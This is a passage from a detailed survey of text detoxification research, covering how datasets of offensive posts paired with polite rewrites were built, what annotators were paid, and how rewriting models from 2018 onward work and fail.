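A classifier labelled 98% of the rewrites non-toxic, and their average similarity to the originals was 0.74. A smaller model trained on the pairs reached 95% and 0.78. But these scores are all automatic, and the same classifier also labelled 31% of the original hate posts non-toxic. It evidently responds more to rude wording than to hateful content, so a non-toxic label is weak evidence that a rewrite has removed the hate.

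The six example pairs in the paper's appendix give a better idea of what happened to the message:

- **Kept.** In a rant about retweets, the model replaced a slur used as a form of address with "everyone" and kept the complaint.
- **Partly dropped.** One post repeated a claim that a politician had a low IQ and added racist and sexist abuse. The rewrite keeps the IQ claim and observes that it "did not include additional negative descriptors", so the author's own attack has become a neutral remark.
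- **Replaced.** A post that used a homophobic slur for anyone who keeps certain secrets became "you're not being open", which is a different accusation.

Another original begins "I hate people who agree with everything I say", which is not hate speech. More importantly, none of the six makes a claim about a whole group, unlike the post about the next village. For such a post, all three results are bad. If the rewriter keeps the claim, the output is hate speech in polite words. If it drops the claim, nothing remains, and if it replaces the claim, the author appears to hold an opinion they never expressed. ParaDeHate shows that a model can remove slurs from many hateful posts, but it does not show that a hateful claim has an inoffensive version.

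In *Proactively Reducing the Hate Intensity of Online Posts via Hate Speech Normalization* (2022), Masud and colleagues aim for the more modest goal of making posts less hateful. According to *HCDIR* (2023), the method measures how intense the hate in a post is, finds the hateful phrases and paraphrases them, as a "stepping stone" towards non-hate. This avoids implying that the post's claim has been removed, but the output may still break a site's rules, so the method is better suited to suggesting edits to an author than to publishing them automatically.

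### A sorting procedure

The most developed plan for combining rewriting with other responses is by Yimam, Dementieva and colleagues (2024), in *Demarked*. They propose scoring each post on its severity, whether it targets a community, its context (a private joke between adults, say, or a public page that children read) and whether it may break the law or the platform's rules. Depending on the result, the site does nothing, rewrites the post, answers it, blocks it, or passes it to a moderator or the authorities. They leave the exact formula open and have not tested the plan. A simpler version, with four outcomes, would ask these questions in order:

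1. **Could the post be a threat, a call for violence or a crime?** If so, send it to a person. This question has to come before any rewriting, because a rewriter can hide the danger. In another ParaDeHate pair, a request that somebody "choke" a noisy spectator became a request to "stop" him. That one was probably just annoyance, but a moderator can't judge a threat after a program has removed it.
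2. **Does the post break the site's rules on offensive language?** If not, leave it, however negative it is. "This timetable is useless and the planners should resign" is harsh but not abusive, and a rewrite could only weaken or distort it.
3. **Without the offensive words, does the author still have a point that the site would accept?** If so, rewrite the post. The post about the "crap" new timetable belongs here, because its complaint about the last bus is worth keeping.
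4. **Is there nothing left, or only the attack itself?** If so, block the post. This covers both "you idiots" and the post about the next village. Blocking is blunt, but it doesn't attribute a made-up opinion to anyone.

Posts that don't clearly fit any of these also go to a human moderator. They include sarcasm, quoted abuse, reclaimed slurs and any post that triggers a refusal from the rewriting model. Human review is slow and expensive, and moderators also disagree with each other, but they can read the rest of the conversation and ask the author what the post meant.

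Yimam and colleagues would treat the post about the next village differently. For aggression against a group, they recommend counterspeech, a reply that explains what is wrong with the post, and they reserve blocking mainly for users who persist or incite violence. Counterspeech restricts speech less than blocking does, but it leaves the insult up for the villagers to read. Which matters more depends on the site, and a children's site would have good reason to block sooner.

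The third question is the hardest to automate, but a site can partly check the answer afterwards by comparing the rewrite with the original. *DetoxLLM* trains a small model to warn when a rewrite has changed the meaning. On a mixture of rewritable and unrewritable texts, the model was right 82.7% of the time, against 79.3% for the best general-purpose paraphrase detector. The test may have been too easy, because people wrote all the rewrites for the rewritable texts and a model wrote the others, so the detector could have learned to tell human from machine wording. A warning is a good reason to send a post to a person, but a rewrite that gets no warning may still have changed the meaning.

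## Collecting pairs of offensive and rewritten posts

Training pairs already exist for some kinds of rewriting. Logacheva and colleagues mention translations of the Bible from different eras, and Wikipedia edits that make a biased sentence neutral. Offensive posts have no such source because, as Troiano and colleagues point out, writers rarely produce the same content in two styles. The polite versions therefore have to be written for the training set, and a rewriter trained on it reproduces the habits, good and bad, of whoever wrote them.

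### The ParaDetox procedure

Logacheva and colleagues paid crowd workers to write and check the rewrites in ParaDetox, the English dataset from 2022. For an earlier dataset of informal and formal sentences, experts did the checking, which was slower and more expensive.

They took their offensive texts from Jigsaw's comments and from the Reddit and Twitter sentences that dos Santos, Melnyk and Padhi had collected for their 2018 rewriter. They trained a toxicity classifier on a million Jigsaw sentences and kept only texts that it labelled offensive with a confidence above 0.8. They also limited the length to between 5 and 20 words, to make the sentences easier to read and rewrite. They then put 7,000 sentences from each source through three tasks on Toloka, a crowdsourcing site:

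1. A worker sees one sentence and types a version that is not offensive and means the same. A worker who finds this impossible can click "I can't rewrite the text" and give a reason. Three workers get each sentence.
2. Other workers see the original and the rewrite together and say whether they mean the same.
3. Others see only the rewrite and say whether it contains offence or swear words.

On the sample screens for these tasks, "You realize that's stupid, don't you?" becomes "Do you realize that's wrong?"

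Three to five workers did each check. Logacheva and colleagues combined the workers' answers using a statistical method that gave more weight to those who usually agreed with the others, and threw out any result with less than 90% confidence.

Workers earned money for a rewrite only if it passed both checks. They could also click "I can't rewrite", so they didn't have to invent bad rewrites for impossible sentences. They earned money for that click only if at least one other worker had done the same for that sentence, so they couldn't get paid just by clicking it every time. Logacheva and colleagues also banned workers who copied the input, typed nonsense words, or answered too quickly to have read the sentence.

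Workers produced 20,437 accepted rewrites, covering 12,610 of the 21,000 sentences. The dataset cost $811.55, or about four cents per accepted rewrite. Logacheva and colleagues published 11,939 of the sentences with their rewrites and kept the other 671 for testing. They also published the sentences that workers had marked as impossible to rewrite, which could help a developer train a model to recognise such posts.

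### What the workers changed

Most workers edited lightly without being told to. They made an average of 1.36 changes per sentence, counting each deleted, inserted or replaced word or run of words as one change. The average sentence shrank from 12.1 words to 10.4. A typical edit turned "some idiots no longer believe in national sovereignty" into "Some people no longer believe in national sovereignty".

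Workers sometimes disagreed on how much to remove. For "delete the page and shut up", one wrote "Delete the page and stay silent", another "please delete the page" and a third "delete the page". All three rewrites passed the checks, although only the first kept the demand to be quiet.

Many workers also made changes unrelated to offence. They corrected typos, punctuation and capital letters, and replaced colloquial phrases with more formal ones. Some replaced neutral words such as "dead" and "murder" with euphemisms, apparently because they thought any sensitive topic was inappropriate.

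The checks could not detect unnecessary changes because they tested only whether a rewrite was faithful and inoffensive. A rewriter trained on these pairs may therefore soften a factual post about a murder. It may also learn to "correct" informal English, a particular concern for speakers of African American English, since classifiers already flag their harmless posts too often.

### How many pairs a rewriter needs

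To find out how much data was necessary, Logacheva and colleagues trained the same encoder-decoder, BART, on different amounts of ParaDetox and calculated its joint score:

| Training data | Joint score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.01 |
| 1,000 pairs | 0.62 |
| One rewrite for each training sentence | 0.65 |
| All rewrites of the training sentences | 0.68 |

The first 1,000 pairs provided nearly all of the improvement. The share of BART's outputs classified as inoffensive rose from 1% with no pairs to 83% with 1,000 and 89% with the full set. BART could already copy a sentence fluently, so it only had to learn what to take out.

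If 1,000 pairs are enough, a team could collect data for a new language for less than $100 at ParaDetox prices. But Logacheva and colleagues warn that the result "needs extra investigation", because it depends on automatic scores. People did not grade the model trained on 1,000 pairs, and for the systems they did grade, the automatic joint score hardly correlated with the human one. The test sentences were also short and came from the same sources as the training data. A thousand pairs may well teach a model to remove common swear words without preparing it for rarer insults.

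### Expert writers and the preceding comment

ParaDetox workers saw each sentence without the surrounding conversation. For *APPDIA*, Atwell, Hassan and Alikhani (2022) collected Reddit comments, each with the comment or post it replied to, and had three sociolinguists rewrite them.

Atwell and colleagues monitored 14 Reddit forums on subjects such as politics and gender rights. They used a classifier trained on OLID to pick out offensive comments, then kept those that moderators later removed. They needed the classifier because more than 60% of removed comments may have broken a forum's own rules without being offensive. The experts rewrote about 2,000 of the resulting 5,800 comments. They discarded any that were already inoffensive or that they could not rewrite without changing the intent.

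The experts first tried to change only the offensive words, and rephrased the whole comment if that wasn't enough. For instance, "You can't do s\*\*\* because you're an idiot" became "You can't do anything because you're not competent", which is milder but still insulting.

Expert rewrites also sometimes change a comment's meaning. One commenter asked what sort of "backward" country somebody lived in, and the rewrite, "What country do you live in?", turns a sneer into a sincere question. Another said that protesters should drag a politician out of his home and hold a public trial. The rewrite, that they "should go for a public trial", hides a threat that a moderator ought to see.

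The evidence for the quality of these rewrites is weaker than for ParaDetox, where other people checked every rewrite. Atwell and colleagues infer from the large word overlap between originals and rewrites that the meaning was preserved, but the question about the country also has a large overlap. Their classifier labeled only 68% of the rewrites inoffensive. That figure probably understates the experts' success, since the classifier also flagged "a rape victim should not be the one to blame".

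The preceding comments are the most distinctive part of the dataset. A reply such as "This is evil" makes sense only if the reader knows what "this" refers to. Atwell and colleagues used software to label how each comment related to the one before it, and gave a rewriter that label along with the comment. Adding the label raised the similarity between the rewriter's outputs and the experts' rewrites from 47.2 to 50.6 on a 100-point scale, but barely changed the share of inoffensive outputs.

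They then added labels for how the parts of the comment related to each other. One of the experts compared 100 outputs from this version with those of a rewriter without labels, and judged that the version with labels preserved the meaning better in 48 cases and worse in 36. This advantage is small and rests on one person's judgment, and the test does not show how much of it came from the preceding comment. The rewriter's input did not include that comment, only a label for its relation to the reply. An LLM could process the whole exchange, so the stored conversations may now be more useful than the labels.

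### Mining existing paraphrases

Logacheva and colleagues also searched for existing pairs in ParaNMT, a huge collection of English paraphrases produced by machine translation. They looked for pairs with a cosine similarity between 0.65 and 0.8 in which their classifier labelled one sentence offensive and the other inoffensive. Below that range, the sentences often weren't paraphrases, and above it they were usually both offensive or both inoffensive.

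About 500,000 pairs qualified. Crowd workers checked a random 6,000 of them and approved 1,393, or 23%. Checking 1,000 pairs cost $17.40, less than half the price of putting 1,000 sentences through the ParaDetox tasks. But workers approved so few that each usable pair cost eight cents, slightly more than a ParaDetox sentence with its rewrites.

The mined pairs were also less useful for training. BART scored 0.55 on J after training on the 1,393 approved pairs, compared with 0.62 for 1,000 ParaDetox pairs. One likely reason is that the two halves of a mined pair differ in more places, with 2.54 changes on average, so the model also learns rewording unrelated to offence. Training on all 500,000 unchecked pairs gave only 0.48, so human checking evidently helped more than having several hundred times as much data.

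### Pairs written by language models

LLMs can write rewrites faster than crowd workers can, so most of the effort goes into checking them. In *SynthDetoxM*, Moskovskiy, Sushko and colleagues (2025) left nearly all of the checking to software. They gave nine open LLMs offensive texts in German, French, Spanish and Russian, along with ten example pairs. Their software discarded refusals and any rewrites that were not much less toxic than the original. For each text, it then selected the rewrite that best combined inoffensiveness with similarity to the original. This produced 16,000 pairs, 4,000 for each language.

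The models sometimes refused to answer or copied the offensive text unchanged. When Moskovskiy and colleagues checked the outputs by hand, they noticed that Qwen 2.5, which supplied the most accepted rewrites, occasionally put Chinese into text in other languages. Automatic selection can also miss a change of meaning. One of their sample pairs turns an insult into a disagreement by rewriting the Russian for "I'm a man and you're sh\*t" as "I'm a man, and you're wrong".

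Moskovskiy and colleagues compared these LLM-written pairs with human-written ones by training the same multilingual model on each. With 400 pairs per language, the model trained on LLM-written pairs scored higher on J in all three languages tested: 0.46 against 0.38 in German, 0.48 against 0.43 in Russian, and 0.42 against 0.34 in Spanish. Using all 4,000 LLM-written pairs per language raised J by only 0.02 to 0.06 more, which fits the ParaDetox finding that the first pairs matter most.

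This result is weaker than it looks. The human-written German data scores 0.45 in another table of the same paper, which almost eliminates the difference. Moskovskiy and colleagues also selected their pairs with the same kinds of toxicity and similarity scores used in the test, so the model may have learned what raises those scores. GPT-4o chose the outputs of the model trained on 400 LLM-written pairs per language in 58% of comparisons, but no people judged the outputs.

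For *AraDetox*, El-Haj (2026) had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each rewrite 10,500 Arabic posts in four varieties (Modern Standard, Gulf, Levantine and Egyptian Arabic), producing 84,000 rewrites in total. Some outputs were refusals, and others described the post instead of rewriting it, with sentences like "The speaker appears unhappy with the government's stance". El-Haj had the models redo these, and a native speaker checked each batch for changed meanings and invented content.

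Three other native speakers then evaluated all eight rewrites of 300 posts, without knowing that LLMs had written them. They judged that 87% to 93% of the rewrites removed the offence and 86% to 93% preserved the meaning, depending on the model and the variety of Arabic. But 12% to 25% added something not in the original, even though the first reviewer was supposed to catch such additions. GPT-5's three dialect versions did this most often, at 24% to 25%.

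El-Haj argues that the additions mostly supplement the meaning, because the meaning scores stayed high, but some of the published examples are harder to defend. The one-word post "Donkeys" became "people who lack the minimum of awareness and understanding" in one version and a complaint about somebody's unacceptable behaviour in another. A rewriter trained on such pairs would learn to add accusations that the original post did not make.

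The dataset also starts from hate speech, which the competitions exclude. In one pair, a post calling atheists cattle was rewritten to call their thinking superficial, which still insults a whole group. El-Haj warns against treating the whole collection as equivalent to human rewrites, and has not yet tested whether training on the dataset produces better models than training on existing Arabic data.

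Two teams tried using LLMs to draft rewrites for the 2025 competition, according to the overview by Dementieva and colleagues. The French team found biases, which the overview does not specify, in its first tests and had a person write all 600 rewrites instead. The Hebrew team had people correct the LLM drafts. It told annotators to watch for rewrites that were too soft, left out important content, added information, used imprecise synonyms or were still offensive.

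LLMs seem to be worse at writing the offensive half of a pair than the rewritten half. *So let's replace this phrase with insult...* (2025) reports that rewriters trained on LLM-generated offensive text all did worse than one trained on human data, by as much as 0.159 on J. The generated insults were too repetitive. One model used "f\*\*\*ing" more than 15,000 times, over twice as often as the most common offensive term in the human data. A team that uses LLMs to write pairs should therefore start from real offensive posts, as Moskovskiy and El-Haj did.

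### From English to 15 languages

Russian was the next language to get a large set of pairs. *MultiParaDetox* (2024) then described how to repeat the procedure in other languages, using Russian, Ukrainian and Spanish as test cases. A team needs a collection of offensive texts, and has to translate the three crowd tasks and adjust the settings.

The 2024 PAN competition on multilingual text detoxification added German, Hindi, Amharic, Arabic and Chinese, bringing the total to nine languages (Dementieva, Moskovskiy and colleagues, 2024, *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2024*). The 2025 competition added Italian, French, Hebrew, Hinglish, Japanese and Tatar, bringing the total to 15.

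| Dataset | Language | Source of offensive texts | Size | Who wrote the rewrites | Licence or access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaDetox | English | Jigsaw, Reddit, Twitter | 12,610 texts, 20,437 rewrites | Crowd workers | OpenRAIL++ |
| Mined pairs | English | ParaNMT paraphrases | 1,393 pairs | Translation software; crowd workers checked | Public |
| APPDIA | English | Removed Reddit comments | About 2,000 pairs | Three sociolinguists | Public |
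| Russian training set | Russian | Online comments | 8,500 texts | Crowd workers | Public |
| 2024 competition | Nine languages | Mostly existing datasets of offensive posts | 1,000 pairs per language | Crowd workers for four languages, mainly hired speakers and researchers for five | 400 pairs per language public at first |
| 2025 additions | Six languages | Social media, forums, Wikipedia | 600 pairs per language | Native speakers, with LLM drafts for Hebrew | Public |
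| SynthDetoxM | German, French, Spanish, Russian | Existing toxicity datasets | 16,000 pairs | Open LLMs | Public |
| AraDetox | Arabic, in four varieties | Ten datasets of hateful or abusive posts | 10,500 texts, 84,000 rewrites | GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash | Public |

Anyone can download a public dataset, but its licence may restrict how the data is used, so a company should check the terms before building a product on it. OpenRAIL++, for example, belongs to a family of licences that allow reuse but prohibit certain harmful uses.

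As the procedure spread, teams relied less on crowd workers. For the five languages added in 2024, they used small groups of native speakers, many with degrees in computer science. One doctoral student wrote all 600 Japanese rewrites, and one linguist wrote the French ones. Using a single writer makes the style more consistent, but the rewrites then reflect one person's judgment of what a good rewrite looks like. That judgment also affected the results of the 2025 competition, which scored systems partly on how closely their outputs resembled these reference rewrites.

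The instructions also changed in 2025, when the organisers told annotators to rephrase offensive words wherever possible and delete them only as a last resort. Some teams added their own rules. For example, annotators working on Tatar had to keep each post's original spelling, since Tatar speakers sometimes type with only Russian letters.

*Contextual Text Style Transfer* (2020), by Cheng, Gan and colleagues, introduced a set of offensive Reddit sentences with inoffensive rewrites. Logacheva and colleagues presented ParaDetox in May 2022 as, to the best of their knowledge, the first parallel dataset for the task, but the 2020 set makes that doubtful. ParaDetox was much more influential, and both competitions adapted its procedure. In October 2022, Atwell and colleagues presented APPDIA as the first public parallel set of offensive Reddit comments with rewrites by expert sociolinguists. ParaDetox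 already contained Reddit sentences, so APPDIA's claim to be first depends on its rewriters being experts.

### Pay and exposure to abuse

ParaDetox was cheap mainly because the workers earned very little. They got $0.02 for a page of five rewrites and $0.01 to $0.03 for a page of twelve checks, depending on the task and their record. At 30 seconds per rewrite, a worker whose rewrites all passed would earn 48 cents an hour. But Logacheva and colleagues report that only a small part of the rewrites were of high quality, and they did not pay for the rest.

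Other teams paid far more. Atwell and colleagues paid their sociolinguists $30 an hour. For the languages added in 2024, Dementieva and colleagues paid annotators in Germany €20 an hour, which was €7.65 above the minimum wage. They paid annotators in Ethiopia $5.80 an hour, which they describe as more than someone with a master's degree earns locally. The Arabic and Hindi annotators were already on university salaries. The price of ParaDetox is therefore a poor guide to what a team would spend if it paid its annotators properly.

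Workers also have to read abuse for hours, and rewriting an insult requires closer attention than labelling it. Logacheva and colleagues do not mention any support for their workers. To stop cheating, they banned anyone who skipped ten pages in a row, but this rule could also punish workers who found the texts upsetting. The annotators for the 2024 languages could stop whenever they wanted and had no daily quota. They worked over about four months and met regularly to discuss problems.

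Having an LLM rewrite the posts reduces this exposure, but somebody still has to compare each rewrite with the original. The 10,500 originals in AraDetox include sectarian and misogynistic abuse. El-Haj obtained ethics board approval and the annotators' informed consent.

### Using the pairs in reverse

Anyone with a set of pairs can swap the two halves and train a model to make inoffensive text offensive. Logacheva and colleagues acknowledge this but doubt that such a model would work well. In ParaDetox, the polite posts are edited versions of real offensive ones. They suggest that edited posts differ from ordinary writing in vocabulary and grammar, much as translations do, so a model trained to rewrite them might struggle with text that people wrote from scratch. They call this a hypothesis and did not test it.

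There are two reasons to doubt this argument. First, ParaDetox workers made so few changes that their rewrites may be much closer to ordinary posts than translations are. Second, the argument concerns the reversed model's input, but the model's output would still imitate real abuse.

Logacheva and colleagues also argue that an abuser hardly needs the pairs, since a simple program can insert obscene phrases into neutral text. This argument has become stronger since 2022, because anyone can now download an LLM that will write offensive text in bulk. The insults these LLMs write are repetitive, so real pairs might still help someone who wanted more convincing abuse. But the offensive sentences in ParaDetox came from existing datasets, so its release mainly added the polite versions.

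Moskovskiy and colleagues likewise warn that people could use their data to build models that spread abuse, but they do not propose a safeguard. The licence on ParaDetox offers little protection, since its terms are unlikely to deter someone planning to harass people.

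## Building a rewriter without matched pairs

The first neural rewriters were trained without matched pairs. When Melnyk and colleagues built theirs in 2018, they knew of no dataset that matched offensive sentences with polite versions. Collecting one still looked unpromising in 2021, when Laugier, Pavlopoulos and colleagues published *Civil Rephrases Of Toxic Texts With Self-Supervised Transformers*. They collected 2,500 answers from crowd workers for 500 toxic sentences, but the workers changed the sentence and did not mark it as impossible to rewrite in only 427 of those answers.

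Researchers trained rewriters on non-parallel data, meaning separate collections of offensive and inoffensive text with no matched pairs. Training on matched pairs and prompting LLMs have since largely replaced this approach, though some newer systems still use parts of it.

### What the model learns from

When offensive posts are paired with human rewrites, a developer can train a model to make the words in the human rewrite more probable. Without pairs, the developer has no correct answer to train on, but can still use a collection of inoffensive posts to learn what acceptable posts look like in general, and each offensive post to determine what its rewrite should be about.

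Shen, Lei and colleagues (2017), in *Style Transfer from Non-Parallel Text by Cross-Alignment*, explain why unmatched texts can be enough by comparing the problem to breaking a code. Suppose someone replaces every word in a pile of texts with a made-up one, always using the same substitute for the same word. A second pile contains different texts on the same subjects in plain English. No text appears in both piles, but if a made-up word combines with other words in a similar pattern to "bus" in the plain texts, it probably means "bus".

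Their system scored 57.4 out of 100 on ciphers of this kind using BLEU, a measure of word overlap with the correct text. They also used it to turn positive reviews negative and negative reviews positive. Human judges found that it changed the sentiment and kept the content in 41.5% of sentences.

Training a rewriter without matched pairs assumes that the offensive and inoffensive posts have the same content and differ only in style. Real posts don't fit this assumption well, since people swear more about some subjects than others and seldom insult someone while agreeing with them. A model that learns to imitate the inoffensive posts may therefore change the subject or the opinion along with the wording.

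### The 2018 system

Melnyk and colleagues' system has one encoder, one decoder and one classifier. The encoder gets each sentence with a label for its style (offensive or inoffensive), and the decoder gets a label for the style it should produce. An attention mechanism lets the decoder focus on different input words as it writes, which makes copying easier. The classifier is a network separate from Davidson's classifier, which had already sorted the sentences into offensive and inoffensive sets.

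Shen and colleagues had trained their classifiers against the decoder. The classifiers learned to distinguish real sentences from transferred ones, while the decoder learned to produce sentences they would misclassify. The 2018 classifier is "collaborative", meaning that training adjusts all three networks to reduce the same total error.

That total has five parts, called losses. Each is −log of the probability that a network assigns to the right answer, so it is 0 at a probability of 1, 0.7 at 1/2 and 4.6 at 1/100. In the formulas, *x* is the original sentence, *s* is its style and *t* is the other style. E is the encoder, *p* is the decoder's probability for a sentence, and *c* is the classifier's probability for a style.

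Take *x* = "what a f\*\*\*ing circus this is", which the trained system turned into *y* = "what a big circus this is".

1. **Rebuild the original:** −log *p*(*x* | E(*x*, *s*), *s*). The encoder reads *x*, and the decoder has to reproduce it with the label "offensive". This teaches the decoder to write sentences and to stay close to its input.
2. **Classify the transferred text:** −log *c*(*t* | *y*). The decoder now gets the label "inoffensive" and writes *y*. The loss is small if the classifier finds *y* inoffensive, and would be large if the swear word were still there.
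3. **Classify the original:** −log *c*(*s* | *x*). The classifier has to recognise *x* as offensive. Its feedback on *y* would be worthless if it could not tell the two styles apart.
4. **Translate back and rebuild:** −log *p*(*x* | E(*y*, *t*), *s*). The encoder reads *y*, and the decoder has to recover *x* from it. If *y* had been "club tomorrow", nothing in it would point to a circus, and the loss would be large.
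5. **Classify the back-translation:** −log *c*(*s* | *z*), where *z* is the sentence that the decoder writes when it turns *y* back into the original style. The classifier should find *z* offensive again.

The second loss pushes the decoder to change the sentence, and the fourth stops it from changing too much. Training adds up all five losses with equal weight and averages them over the offensive and inoffensive sentences. Inoffensive sentences go through the same process in reverse, so the system also learns to make polite text offensive, although Melnyk and colleagues tested only the rewriting of offensive text into inoffensive text.

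The networks were tiny by current standards. The encoder and decoder each had a single layer of 200 units and started from random values, with no earlier training on general text. Their vocabulary was limited to words that occurred at least 20 times in the Twitter data or 70 times in the Reddit data, and a placeholder replaced all other words. A rare misspelling of a swear word would therefore have been replaced by the same placeholder as a rare place name.

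### Results and the "big" problem

Melnyk and colleagues compared their system with the one by Shen and colleagues, then removed parts of their own to see what each contributed. Accuracy is the share of outputs that Davidson's classifier labelled inoffensive. Content preservation compares the word embeddings of the output and the original, with 1 as the best score. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model trained on the inoffensive posts predicts the output, so lower is better. A perplexity of 100 means that, on average, the model predicted the next word only as well as a random choice among 100 equally likely words.

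| Data | System | Accuracy | Content preservation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Shen and colleagues | 87.66% | 0.894 | 93.59 |
| Reddit | 2018 system | 99.54% | 0.933 | 115.75 |
| Twitter | Shen and colleagues | 95.36% | 0.891 | 90.97 |
| Twitter | 2018 system | 99.63% | 0.947 | 162.75 |
| Twitter | Without attention | 99.88% | 0.939 | 196.65 |
| Twitter | Without back-translation | 97.08% | 0.938 | 257.93 |
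| Twitter | Without either | 100.0% | 0.876 | 751.56 |

The 2018 system did better than the older one on accuracy and content preservation but worse on perplexity. The sample outputs clearly show its advantage on content. In a sentence that began "for f\*\*k sake" and went on "first world problems are the worst", it changed only the swear word, to "hell". The older system returned "for the money, are one different countries".

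The accuracy figures are less reliable because the classifier that produced them had also labelled the training data. The content scores are also hard to interpret. The version without attention and back-translation was nearly useless but still scored 0.876, only about 0.07 below a good system.

That stripped-down version shows why the system needs a check on content. Its accuracy was perfect, but its perplexity was more than four times that of the full system. Attention and back-translation both encourage the decoder to copy words from the input. Without them, almost any inoffensive string of words can pass the classifier, and the transfer step has no penalty for gibberish.

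The full system's relatively high perplexity probably comes from replacing a particular swear word with the same harmless word, often "big", almost everywhere it appeared. This worked in the circus example, but it also produced "what big century are you living in?" and "life is so big cheap to some people". Melnyk and colleagues don't explain why the system did this. Back-translation may have encouraged it, since a fixed substitute is easy to turn back into the original swear word.

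Another of their examples, "you're big pathetic", is ungrammatical and still insulting. The system had learned to remove the swear word, which was mostly what the classifier responded to.

### The same loop with a pre-trained model

Laugier and colleagues kept the back-translation but started from T5, an encoder-decoder that Google had trained on a huge amount of text. They also dropped the classifier from training, because its feedback is hard to pass back to a decoder. Training adjusts a network's numbers slightly in whichever direction reduces the error. But a decoder picks whole words, so a tiny adjustment usually leaves the text unchanged and doesn't show which direction is better. Workarounds exist, but they can be slow and unstable.

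The CAE-T5 model learned from two tasks. In one, the training program hid or swapped about 15% of the words in a comment, and the model had to restore the original. In the other, the model rewrote a comment in the opposite style and then had to recover the original from that rewrite. A short code at the start of the decoder's input set the style of the output. The training data, taken from Civil Comments, consisted of about 90,000 sentences that a classifier scored above 0.9 for toxicity and 5.7 million that it scored below 0.1.

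CAE-T5's outputs were more fluent, but most still failed. Crowd workers rated rewrites of 100 toxic comments from 1 to 5 for civility, fluency and content. 13% of CAE-T5's rewrites scored at least 4 on all three, compared with 5% or 6% for the four other systems. When Laugier and colleagues checked 100 outputs themselves, they found invented content in 34% and unnecessary additions in 17%.

Some rewrites also reversed the commenter's opinion. A comment calling a post "absolutely the most idiotic" the commenter had ever read became one calling it "absolutely the most important". Laugier and colleagues attribute this to the training data, in which toxic comments also tend to be negative, so the model learns to make comments supportive rather than just civil. Such errors are to be expected when the two sets of training comments differ in more than style.

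### Editing single words

Another group of methods finds the offensive words and replaces only those, or at least tries to keep the rest. Tran, Zhang and Soleymani (2020), in *Towards A Friendly Online Community*, defined a sentence as offensive if it contained any of 1,580 listed words. They collected 350,000 offensive and 7 million inoffensive sentences from two political forums on Reddit. Their method has four steps, which might treat "The damn bus was late again" like this:

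1. **Retrieve.** The program reduces the sentence to its parts of speech (article, swear word, noun, verb, adjective, adverb) and searches the inoffensive pile for the ten most similar patterns. One might be article, adjective, noun, verb, adjective, adverb.
2. **Generate.** It puts the original words into matching slots in every possible way. "Late" fits either adjective slot, which gives "The ___ bus was late again" and "The late bus was ___ again". A language model called RoBERTa, which can predict missing words, then fills the gaps with words that are not on the list.
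3. **Edit.** A small T5 model repairs word order and grammar.
4. **Select.** The program discards any candidate with a listed word and keeps the one with the best combined score for fluency and word overlap with the original.

Tran and colleagues made the training pairs for the editing model automatically. They ran 60,000 inoffensive sentences through the first two steps, which garbled them, and got 780,000 pairs of garbled and original sentences without any human rewriting. They then trained T5 to turn the garbled versions back into the originals.

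The final outputs contained no listed word in 99.6% of cases. Their perplexity was 449, close to the original sentences' 458, whereas deleting the listed words gave 1,260. Three judges rated outputs for 100 sentences and found 46% successful, compared with 40% without the editing step and 18% for the better of the two older systems they rated. Tran and colleagues also report a content score of 0.965, higher than the 2018 system's 0.933, but the comparison means little because the two systems rewrote different posts and used different definitions of offence.

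Filling a gap can also add information. If RoBERTa filled the gap in the bus example with "first", the result would be "The first bus was late again", which is fluent and inoffensive but adds a claim that the author did not make.

CondBERT edits the post directly instead of using sentence patterns. As Hallinan and colleagues describe it, a simple classifier learns a weight for each word from toxic and non-toxic text, and the program blanks out the words with the most toxic weights. BERT, a model that predicts missing words, then suggests replacements. *Methods for Detoxification of Texts for the Russian Language* (2021) applied the method to Russian and let BERT fill one gap with several words, which matters when a swear word has no one-word equivalent. *Text Detoxification using Large Pre-trained Neural Models* (2021) did the same for English.

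### Steering a paraphraser

The same English paper introduced ParaGeDi, which rewrites the whole sentence. It combines a paraphraser, which restates a sentence in other words, with a smaller language model trained to write in both toxic and non-toxic styles. The paraphraser keeps the output close to the original meaning, while the smaller model steers it away from toxic words.

At each step, the paraphraser gives every possible next word *w* a probability *p*(*w*). The smaller model calculates how probable the text so far, including *w*, would be in the non-toxic style (*a*) and in the toxic style (*b*). In simplified form, the program then ranks the words by

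*p*(*w*) × (*a* / (*a* + *b*))^*k*,

where a larger *k* means stronger steering. Suppose the original is "your types of examples are idiotic", and the paraphraser has reached the last word. It might give "idiotic" a probability of 0.5 and "weird" 0.2. If the fraction in brackets is 0.02 for "idiotic" and 0.8 for "weird", then with *k* = 1 the scores are 0.01 and 0.16, and "weird" wins. These numbers are invented, but "weird" is the word ParaGeDi actually chose for this sentence when Logacheva and colleagues tested it.

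Their other examples show how both methods go wrong:

| Original | CondBERT | ParaGeDi |
|---|---|---|
| "your types of examples are idiotic" | "your types of examples are very interesting" | "Your types of examples are weird" |
| "economies of venezuela, iraq, etc still sh\*t" | Last word becomes "exist today" | Last word becomes "intact" |
| "f\*ck you, i wont do what you tell me" | First two words become "unless i tell you" | "Fick, I'll do what you say" |

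CondBERT always has to fill the gap, and many words that fit grammatically change the meaning. Filling it with "very interesting" turns an insult into a compliment. ParaGeDi writes the sentence from scratch, so it can also change harmless words. In the last example, it turned a refusal into a promise to obey and replaced the swear word with a near-copy.

On the ParaDetox test set, CondBERT and ParaGeDi each had a joint score of 0.62, compared with 0.46 for deleting swear words and 0.68 for BART trained on pairs. Human raters favoured BART by a much larger margin. CondBERT and ParaGeDi still serve as baselines. On the hate speech in ParaDeHate, Yuan and colleagues found that both methods matched the 95% non-toxic rate of the model trained on pairs, but their similarity to the originals was lower, at 0.62 for CondBERT and 0.72 for ParaGeDi, compared with 0.78 for the trained model.

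### Offence without offensive words

Melnyk and colleagues acknowledge that their system and others of its time work well only when the offence is "lexical", meaning that changing or removing a few words is enough to fix it. They do not expect such systems to work when someone uses ordinarily inoffensive words offensively.

Word-list systems miss sarcasm and hostile claims that contain no listed word. "Brilliant work, planners" is already inoffensive by Tran and colleagues' definition. CondBERT has a similar weakness because its classifier gives each word the same weight in every context. A system that learns from a sentence classifier could in principle do better, but only if the classifier recognises sarcasm and hostile claims.

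In their article for a general audience, Melnyk and colleagues were more hopeful, expecting that better versions of their model, trained on far more data, would cope with hate speech, racism and sexism. More data might help a model recognise such posts, but some of these posts have no inoffensive version for it to learn.

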